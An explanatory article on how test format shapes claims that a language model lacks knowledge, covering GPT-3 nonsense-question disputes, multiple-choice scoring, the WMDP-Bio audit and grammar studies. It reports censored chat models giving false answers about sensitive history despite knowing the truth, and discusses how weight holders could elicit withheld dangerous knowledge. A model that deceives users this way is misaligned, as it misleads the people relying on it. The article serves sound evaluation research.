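# How evaluation format changes conclusions about whether a language model lacks some knowledge

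## What does it mean to say that a model does not know something?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. It learns to do this from websites, books and other documents, and picks up many facts in the process. Developers, regulators and outside researchers run tests to find out which facts it has learned. Some tests cover knowledge that people want a model to have, such as medicine or law. Others cover knowledge that people would rather it lacked, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, and a developer can cite a low score on these as a reason to think the model is safe. An *absence claim* is a statement that a model lacks some knowledge or capability, based on its failing a test. The same model can fail one test of a fact and pass another, so readers need to know which test an absence claim is based on.

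### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At a temperature setting of zero, the program always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it draws one at random according to the probabilities.

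This makes it unclear what counts as "the model's answer". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Sydney a probability of 50% and Canberra 40%. At temperature zero it will write Sydney every time, even though it would write Canberra, the right answer, about four times in ten if the program sampled from those probabilities. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, pointed out that some of the model's widely shared errors had arisen in this way. A single random draw is no more reliable. For *All your questions answered*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, the blogger asked GPT-3 ten times how many legs a horse has. One answer was wrong, two were right, and seven were right but strange, such as a remark that the horse's nose does not count as a leg.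 When asked how many eyes a horse has, GPT-3 was right once in ten tries.

The original GPT-3 was a *base model*, trained only to continue text. Most people now use *chat models*, which developers make by training a base model further to act as an assistant. A chat model receives a conversation formatted with a *chat template*, which marks the user and assistant turns. The further training changes which continuations are likely and can teach the model to decline some questions, but it may leave most of the model's factual knowledge unchanged.

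An evaluator can use four kinds of evidence of what a model knows. The easiest to get is the text the model writes. The probabilities behind that text show how likely the model was to give a different answer. The activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes while making a prediction, may contain information that does not appear in the text. The evaluator can also train the model further and see how its behaviour changes. Outsiders who test a commercial model often see only its text, because access to activations and full control over training require the model's weights, the stored numbers that training sets.

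### One fact in six formats

The capital of Australia makes a convenient example, because Sydney is larger and more famous than Canberra and therefore a tempting mistake.

The *chat question* is the simplest format. The evaluator asks for Australia's capital inside the chat template, the model writes its own reply (*open-ended generation*), and a person or another model grades it. A reply passes if it names Canberra. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes two such replies. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, gave the correct answer in one sentence. A second model, trained with the paper's method, wrote the same sentence but then falsely claimed that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than three million inhabitants. Both replies pass because the test only covers the capital's name.

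In *raw completion* the evaluator leaves out the template, supplies "The capital of Australia is" and lets the model continue. The model succeeds if its continuation names Canberra or, where the evaluator can see probabilities, if it gives Canberra a higher probability than any other city. A continuation can also be true without naming the city, such as "a planned city in the south-east". Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, had this problem with chat-trained models, which have learned to answer questions more than to continue documents, so they ran a second version that puts a direct question after the same text.

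A *multiple-choice* question about Australia's capital shows the model the answer among other options, such as Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. This tests *recognition*, the ability to pick out the answer on sight, whereas the chat question tests *recall*, the ability to produce it unaided. *Letter scoring* counts the model as correct if it assigns the letter beside Canberra the highest probability of the four. *Text scoring*, or cloze, leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each city's name as the answer. With four options, random guessing succeeds one time in four.

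The evaluator can also ask whether the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. A model that guesses at random will be right half the time, and one that agrees with every statement will always be right. A fair test therefore also includes the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model passes only if it accepts the first statement and rejects the second.

A *probe* tests the model's activations instead of its answer. The evaluator runs many true and false statements through the model, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to separate the true from the false. The classifier then labels the two statements about Australia, which were not in its training data. The probe succeeds if both labels are correct, but this result depends on the classifier as well as the model, and the model on its own might still write Sydney.

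The test by *further training* can be applied to a model that says in chat that Australia's capital is Sydney. The evaluator briefly trains the model on the capitals of other countries, leaving out Australia, and asks again. The test succeeds if the model now answers Canberra, which the new training material did not contain. If the material had included a sentence about Canberra, a correct answer would show only that the model can learn. This mistake, in which a test supplies the knowledge it was meant to detect, is called *information injection*.

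### The parts of an absence claim

To judge a claim that a model does not know something, a reader needs to know which model was tested, on which facts, in what format, and what score counted as a pass. "The model does not know the capital of Australia" specifies only the fact.

Identifying a model requires more than its brand name. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recommend stating the version and whether it is a foundation model or a fine-tuned variant. They also recommend reporting whether the model was used through raw access or an assistant interface, the temperature, any tools, and the limit on tokens or queries. These details matter more as models gain tools and memory and take on long tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that results for such systems may depend substantially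 on the configuration and the test set-up.

A claim that a model does not know something also needs to specify which facts were tested. No test covers a whole subject, so a claim about "geography" or "virology" rests on a sample of questions and assumes that the rest of the subject resembles it. The test format determines whether the model had to produce the answer, recognise it or only contain some trace of it.

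The pass mark is easy to overlook, but it can by itself change whether a model is judged to know a fact. Calderon and colleagues collected eight responses to every question and counted a question as passed when more than half of the gradable responses were right. They then set two rules for facts. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes either of two tasks that involve reproducing it in a context like the one it was learned from. A fact counts as *known* only if the model passes all four ordinary questions about it, two of which are asked in reverse. A model that can name the capital of Australia but cannot say which country has Canberra as its capital would fail the second rule and might satisfy the first. Neither rule is mistaken, because they test different abilities and "know" can refer to either.

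### The GPT-3 dispute of 2020

An early public dispute over claims that a model lacks some knowledge began in July 2020, when Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which he questioned OpenAI's new base model. Because GPT-3 only continued text, Lacker put OpenAI's suggested default prompt, a short list of sensible questions with correct answers, before each new question. GPT-3 did well on trivia and on much of common sense. When asked nonsense questions, however, it answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 did not quite know how to call a question nonsense or admit ignorance. He also noted that a different prompt could change the model's behaviour drastically, and that the default prompt contained no nonsense questions.

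Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, supplied the different prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks. Arram Sabeti tested the idea at greater length in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. For the same question, he found that the first word of "yo be real" had a probability of 35.91%. The runner-up, which led to the answer that a quoit has two, had 17.50%, so the earlier reply was still possible but no longer the most likely. With a longer list of examples, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible ones as sensible.

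The seven sensible questions that GPT-3 rejected matter as much as its 14 successes, because a model that said "yo be real" to everything would have scored 15 out of 15. Five of the seven were unanswerable in practice, such as a request for a private password. Sabeti also found that incidental wording in the examples affected GPT-3's responses. It dismissed a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and stopped doing so once Sabeti added sensible "How" questions to the examples.

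Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting heavily with GPT-3, concluded on 17 July 2020 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern reported nearly always finding a better prompt and better settings, and wrote that "the failure was mine".

The argument revived in June 2022, after Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender used new nonsense questions in *The Economist* to argue that GPT-3 was hollow beneath its surface. In response, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, by the LessWrong forum user rictic, used a "yo be real" prompt with a later version of the model, which separated their nonsense from real questions on the first attempt. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that the model was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", for meaningful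 questions that the model could not answer, and reported all of the roughly 25 questions tried with the new prompt.

The suspicion was partly right. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting lies within a mile of a hot dog stand, although both questions are meaningful, if odd. It answered "I don't know" to several easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it gave a substantive answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. From this very small sample, Davis judged that it told the three categories apart better than chance, but certainly not reliably. GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the questions it had answered with "I don't know" when they were put in rictic's exact wording, which did not offer that reply.

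A commenter on rictic's post objected that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model needs strong evidence before it treats a question as nonsense. A prompt that announces nonsense in advance greatly reduces the evidence needed, and the model might then rely on simple cues, such as words from distant subjects in one sentence. On this view, the new prompt supplied part of the ability being tested. The objection has force, but the dispute conflated two claims about what GPT-3 lacks, and the objection applies to only one. Sabeti's results refuted the claim that GPT-3 cannot tell nonsense from sense, but not the claim that it does not object to nonsense unless warned.

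The second claim still applies to later models, but to widely varying degrees. Arena, which publishes comparisons of models, reported in 2026 on a test of 100 nonsense questions that used real technical terms. Across 88 configurations, models clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions, and in several model families turning on extended reasoning lowered that rate.

### Why a pass outweighs a fail

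Gwern's maxim holds because one success is enough to show that some method can get the answer from the model's weights, whereas a failure shows only that the method tried did not work. Showing that the knowledge is absent would require every possible method to fail, including those nobody has thought of. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "by now a commonplace" that tests can establish only a lower bound on capability.

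A model can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a working procedure, and the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result depended on both the model and the evaluators' *elicitation*, which is whatever an evaluator does to get a model to show what it knows, from wording a prompt to further training. Exploiting software flaws is a skill rather than a single fact, but a model's failure to state a fact can depend on elicitation in the same way.

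Both halves of the maxim need qualification. A pass proves knowledge only if the evaluator has ruled out a lucky guess and information injection. A fail doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, but it is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the test would succeed if the model had the knowledge. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows some fact, and that lucky guesses can be ignored. If the test detects 90% of the facts a model knows, a fail lowers that chance to about 9%. If the test detects only 30%, a fail lowers it to about 41%.

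A *positive control* runs the same test on facts the model is known to hold, to estimate how often the test detects knowledge that is there. If the test misses many of these facts, failing it is not good evidence that the model lacks a fact. The control facts must also resemble the target facts. Naming the capitals of France and Japan shows that a model can handle the format, but provides little evidence that the test would detect knowledge of a much more obscure fact.

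### Three readings of "lacks"

A model that keeps answering Sydney may lack the right answer in quite different senses.

The fact may *not be stored*. Nothing in the weights then connects Canberra with being Australia's capital, perhaps because the training text never mentioned it or the model was too small to retain it. Better questions will not help, and the model can answer correctly only by guessing, working the answer out from other facts, or being taught it.

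A fact that a model fails to give may be *stored but not retrievable*, at least by the methods the evaluator tried. Calderon and colleagues call missing facts "empty shelves" and stored but inaccessible ones "lost keys". In their example, a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band first played there. A fact leaves this category when someone finds a wording that retrieves it, even if the model has not changed. Small models also produce failures that look like this in ordinary use. In a transcript printed in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small reasoning model was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in and concluded that it was Petersham, although the question contained the answer. Its reasoning also called Sydney "the capital", which could be the common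 mistake about Australia or a correct statement about New South Wales.

A fact may also be *retrievable but withheld*, meaning that the model can produce the answer but its training has made it say something else or decline. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. On 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, two Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, which showed that they could produce the facts. Changing the format raised the share of truthful answers, as did further training on unrelated material, but no method removed the falsehoods entirely. When asked to judge their own replies, the censored models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.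 The researchers had picked questions that drew especially inaccurate answers, so the results show that withholding happens but not how common it is.

The three conditions can look identical in a chat window. The difference matters most when the knowledge is dangerous, because somebody who obtains the weights can try other formats and train the model further. That person has to look elsewhere for a fact that is not stored, but recovering one that the model stores and merely does not state may take little work.

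## Why do multiple-choice and open-ended tests disagree about the same facts?

Seeing the right answer among the options usually makes a question easier, but the model also has to match its answer to a letter and reject three wrong answers, some of them plausible. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate or understate what the model could answer unaided. The scoring rule can also change the result.

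### Two ways to score one question

Letter scoring compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token:

letter score of option i = P(letter i | question and all options)

Text scoring starts from the probability of each answer's full text after the question alone. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so long answers tend to look improbable merely because they are long. The usual correction takes the logarithm and divides by length:

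text score of option i = ln P(answer i | question) / length of answer i

Under both rules, the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Evaluators measure length in tokens, characters or bytes. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes two alternatives. One makes no correction, and the other divides the answer's probability by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, without the question.

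The table works through one question with invented probabilities, on the assumption that each city's name is a single token.

| Option | Letter probability | Text probability | Log per token | Log per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.116 |
| B. Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.03 | −3.51 | −0.390 |
| C. Canberra | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.100 |
| D. Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.921 |

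The model passes under letter scoring, which picks Canberra, but fails under per-token text scoring, which picks Sydney. Per-character text scoring picks Canberra again, but only because "Canberra" has two more letters than "Sydney". Comparing each answer's probability with and without the question would favor Canberra for a better reason. If the bare prompt "Answer:" gave Sydney a probability of 0.002 and Canberra 0.0005, the question would have made Sydney 250 times more likely and Canberra 900 times more likely.

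Gu and colleagues tried the corrections on 15 base models and ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that no single correction was best everywhere. The choice between scoring letters and scoring text can matter more. They found published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, of 60.2% with text scoring and 78.6% with letter scoring, both with 25 worked examples in the prompt. The model was about level with the older Llama 2 13B under text scoring, where the older model scored 59.4%, but 11 points ahead of it under letter scoring.

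### How the options help

The simplest way answer options help is by letting a model recognize an answer it might not produce on its own. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with them and 50.9% without, and the two models built specially for medicine lost the most. Some of this loss comes from the questions themselves, because the researchers removed the options from every question in three exam sets, including any that make little sense without them. Stronger models may need the options less. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), multiple-choice accuracy was higher than free-answer accuracy by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the weaker GPT-4o mini.

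Multiple-choice tests can also miss most of the damage to a model's recall, because the model may still recognize answers it can no longer produce. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller. Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. As a share of the accuracy each format had to lose, the average drop was 5% for multiple choice and 21% for open answers. When the models saw the candidate answers but had to write out their choice, the drop was 10%.

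Options also let a model work backwards. Given "3x + 5 = 14" and four possible values of x, it can try each value without solving the equation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared picking an option with writing a program that computes the answer. It still found a gap of 12 to 27 points after removing questions with faulty answer keys and correcting for lucky guesses. Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of writing a program.

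A common correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. With four options, the share of answers it knows is (score − 0.25) / 0.75, so a score of 40% implies that it knows 20% of the answers. The assumption fails if the wording of the options gives the answer away.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. The second approach uses knowledge that the question was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore argues that success without the question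 does not by itself prove a test faulty, and recommends reading the model's reasoning to see how it chose its answer.

Language models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) reports that models shown only the options significantly beat the strategy of always giving the most frequent answer in 11 of 12 cases. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to pick out right answers from the options alone. On questions held out from training, it scored 39% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and these may differ in style from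 the right answers.

These trained classifiers show that clues exist, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The clues may also be unnecessary when a model is given the question.

### The audit of WMDP-Bio

Clues matter especially when a test is supposed to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a public test of 1,273 four-option questions by subject experts. It covers six areas, including virology, genetic methods and the history of biological weapons. The questions test *proxy knowledge*, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but that a person with dangerous expertise would probably know. The test does not measure laboratory skill or the ability to plan and carry out a project.

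*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) audited WMDP before using it to compare models. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. When shown the options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3's score probably didn't come from memorizing the test, because its reported training data ended in December 2023 and WMDP was published in March 2024.

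All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were probably using many of the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version. Subtracting the removed questions gives the three models options-only scores between 27% and 34% on the remaining 868. The scores dropped partly because the researchers removed questions that these same models had answered correctly. Another model might find clues that all three missed.

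Removing the guessable questions greatly lowered the estimate of what a model knows. A model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on unfiltered data scored 52.79% on the whole test, 73.33% on the 405 guessable questions and 43.20% on the remaining questions. After correcting for guessing, the estimated share of answers it knows is 37% based on the whole test and 24% based on the remaining questions. The true figure could lie between these, because some guessable questions may also test facts that the model knows. Even a model trained without the relevant biology texts got about half of the guessable questions right.

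O'Brien and colleagues also prepared a version for text scoring. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that need visible options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept the other 1,076. Text scoring prevents the model from comparing the options to find the odd one out, but answer length could still affect the score. A correction that happens to favour long answers would raise scores on a test in which the longest answer is so often right.

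### How the options can hide knowledge

Answer options can also make a model fail a question it could have answered without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of models that listen to recordings, asked the same questions in both formats. Leaving aside the 39% of cases with a partly correct open answer, models were right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and only in the open format in 6%. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

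Requiring the answer as a letter causes a different kind of failure. A model may assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer but fail to connect that text to its letter. It may also tend to pick one position, such as A, whatever option appears there. A base model may never have learned to answer from a list of labelled options, particularly if it is small or early in training.

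*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letter and text scoring across 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Task | Letter scoring | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 77.8% | 41.5% |
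| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts with reasoning | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank in a sentence | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Letters worked better for questions that require comparing the options, and text worked better for passages the model had to continue. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a passage is closer to what models do in training. The type of model mattered too. The base version of Mistral Small 24B scored 25% on HellaSwag with letters, no better than guessing, and 81% with text. The chat-trained version scored 86% with letters and 81% with text, and was the only one of the 22 models to do better on HellaSwag with letters.

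The base version scored 93% on ARC-Challenge when answering with letters, so it had no general problem with that format. One worked example raised its HellaSwag score with letters from 25% to 75%, and ten raised it to 82%. An evaluator who saw only the 25% score might have reported that the model lacked common sense about everyday scenes.

Text scoring can fail just as badly. The base version of Qwen3 8B scored 31% on CommonsenseQA with text scoring and no examples, but 71% with one example. Lee and colleagues' text prompts did not include "Answer:" after the question, so the model may not have treated what followed as an answer. Examples do not always help. With ten examples, the small Llama 3.2 1B fell from 42% to 32% on MMLU with letter scoring but rose from 34% to 38% with text scoring, making text the higher-scoring format.

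Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose the better format for each question. It beat the better single format by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. They interpret these gains as ability that a fixed format had hidden. But they list the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If this means the position of the correct option, the classifier could have chosen letter scoring whenever the letter the model tends to pick was correct.

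The reported figures fit that explanation. On PIQA, which has two options, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49% with letters and 77% with text. The 49% is about what it would score by always choosing the same letter. If it did, using letters whenever that letter was correct and text otherwise would give about 88%, and the classifier achieved 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72%, against a reported 71.8%. Much of the gain may therefore come from information injection.

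Evaluators can check whether an unfamiliar format explains a low score by training the model further on multiple-choice documents. O'Brien and colleagues did this with two models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They used 98,764 documents, after removing any that might teach the biology in question. Both models' scores on the robust version of WMDP-Bio rose by only about two points. These models had already seen many questions and instructions in training, so the result does not carry over to base models in general.

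As a simpler precaution, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested models with both answer letters and answer text on most multiple-choice benchmarks and kept the better score. This suits a claim that a model lacks some knowledge, because a pass in either format is evidence against that claim.

### Grading free answers against a reference

An evaluator can avoid the problems with answer options by leaving them out, but grading is then harder because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*. The tested model is given only the question and writes a reply. Another model then receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the question asks for Australia's capital and the reference is "Canberra", the grading model can accept "It's Canberra, not Sydney" without knowing the capital itself.

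Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching on difficult problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 when given the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85% of its errors, it marked a model correct that had failed to produce the answer on its own.

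Another variant showed the model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. Overall accuracy was about 50%, close to answer matching's 52%, but agreement with the program was only 0.43. Two formats can thus give nearly the same overall accuracy but differ on which questions the model can answer, which matters for any claim about a particular fact.

Text scoring did worst, at 0.07. MATH problems require several steps of working, which text scoring doesn't let the model write out, so this figure is weak evidence about simple facts. The comparison also treats the free answer as the ground truth. It shows that multiple choice is a poor substitute for asking a model to produce an answer, but a model that recognises an answer it cannot produce still has some knowledge of it.

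People graded 800 written answers on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Recent models doing answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. On GPQA-Diamond, models scored more than 20 points lower without answer options. This is better evidence than the drop on the medical exams, because Chandak and colleagues had removed questions that were unclear without options or had several right answers.

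That filtering removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the grader would wrongly accept a vague reply or several answers at once, such as "Sydney or Canberra".

### One item in four formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. They wrote three versions of each item in each format and counted the item as passed in that format if the model got at least two right. On the held-out test items, GLM4-9B passed 63% as true-or-false statements, 48% as multiple choice, 25% as fill-in-the-blank sentences and 27% as open questions.

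The model passed 77% of items in at least one format but only 12% in all four. An evaluator could report that it failed to show knowledge of 23% of the items if passing any format is enough, or 88% if it must pass all four. Guessing inflates the 77%, because a random guess passes the true-or-false format half the time.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model on other items in all four formats, which raised the share of test items it passed in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. Training on multiple choice alone, with about half as much material, raised the multiple-choice score from 48% to 53% but left the share passed in every format at 12.1%. A control with the same amount of material, 30% of whose items appeared in all four formats, raised that share to between 17% and 18%, so the variety of formats mattered, not only the amount of training. Because no test item appeared in the training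 material, the gain probably came mostly from better use of what the model had already learned, although training on the same subjects could also have taught it related facts.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

A program can grade multiple-choice answers without another model's judgement, and results are easier to compare when many laboratories use the same questions. Letter scoring also needs only one prediction per question, but this advantage disappears if models reason before choosing. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote more when given options than when given only the question. They still suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer matching, because a model that does well only with the model-graded method may be exploiting a flaw in the grader.

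Base models are the strongest reason to keep multiple-choice tests. Gu and colleagues note that small models and those early in training give little useful signal on tasks that require written answers. Letter and text scoring can still compare the probabilities these models assign to fixed answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses text scoring for base models and written answers for models trained to follow instructions.

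Because seeing the options helps a model, failing to pick Canberra from a list is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know the answer than failing to write it without options. This holds only if the model passes a positive control showing that it can answer by letter, and if its failure doesn't depend on the order of the options or on one especially tempting wrong answer.

A model can score no better than guessing overall and still know some of the facts. On the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions, a model that guesses every answer at random will usually score between 22% and 28%. A model that knew about 30 of the answers and guessed the rest would average about 28%, so its score could easily fall within that range.

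## What does a chat question miss that probabilities and raw completion show?

A chat question without answer options still tests more than knowledge. The model must also interpret the request and state what it has learned, and chat training may have taught it to say something else. The added difficulty of interpreting the request is clearest in grammar, where two groups of researchers tested some of the same models on the same constructions and reached opposite conclusions.

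### Two ways to test a rule of grammar

An evaluator can use two methods to test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. The first is to give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. "Are" is correct because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The second is to ask the model which word should come next, or whether a finished sentence is good English. Linguists call the answer a *metalinguistic judgement*, meaning a statement about language.

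Hu and Levy (2023) argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that asking a model a question tests more than whether it has learned the rule. The model must also interpret the question, apply the rule to a quoted sentence and report the result. Comparing probabilities avoids these extra steps because it uses the predictions the model makes anyway.

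They compared the two methods on four tasks. The first was to predict the last word of a sentence. The second was to choose the more plausible of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" for what an archer released. The other two tasks used *minimal pairs*, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one task the model judged each sentence separately, and in the other it saw both and picked the better one. The six models were three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

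Probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison, and the exceptions were all in the two word-level tasks. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities.

The task with separate judgements favoured probabilities. For full marks on the prompt, a model had to favour "Yes" for every good sentence and "No" for every bad one, while for full marks on probabilities it only had to give the good sentence in each pair a higher probability than the bad one. A model that leans towards "Yes" would therefore lose marks only on the prompt. Showing both sentences together removes this problem. It raised the prompted scores of every model that had been doing better than chance, but probabilities still scored higher.

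Hu and Levy concluded that failures on such prompts "cannot be taken as conclusive evidence" that a model lacks a linguistic generalization. They didn't give the models worked examples, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's errors can't be excused as slips. A person who makes a slip of grammar can correct it given more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has, so its failures show what it has learned. Hu and Levy replied that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can contain information that it doesn't use when asked about those sentences. They also pointed out that worked examples, or room to write out reasoning, can correct a model's errors without changing its weights.

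### The dispute over 80 sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. The models were davinci-002 and davinci-003, both GPT-3 models, and ChatGPT as it stood in February 2023. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

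Average accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, and no model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The models answered yes about 75% of the time, and davinci-003 did so 89% of the time. Given its overall accuracy of 56%, this implies that davinci-003 accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but rejected only about 17% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also often changed their answers when asked the same question again. People who judged the same sentences were more consistent, and far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

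Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were not sensitive to violations of grammar. They expected critics to reply that the models had not understood the task, and answered that models issue a warning when they cannot carry out a request, and none had appeared. This argument is weak, because a model can reply fluently to a question it has misread. They also argued that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language.

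A positive control would have helped to settle this. The researchers used one with the human participants, who had to accept "The new door is red" and reject the same words in scrambled order. They excluded 14 people who failed. They describe no such check for the models. If a model had also accepted the scrambled sentence, its yes answers to the other sentences would have been weak evidence about its knowledge of grammar.

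*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) scored the same constructions by probability. It paired each sentence with a counterpart that differed only in the relevant feature, then compared the probabilities that davinci-002 and davinci-003 assigned to the two sentences. The models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every construction except centre embedding, in which clauses are nested inside each other, as in "The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale". People had scored only 47% on these sentences, also below chance.

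The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more people had judged it grammatical, with correlations of about 0.7. Hu and colleagues also questioned the original study's grammaticality labels. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which that study had marked as ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues also found that people had pressed one key for correct and another for incorrect, whereas the models had replied freely. When the researchers gave the models the same instructions as the people, davinci-002 and davinci-003 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people when graded with the original answer key.

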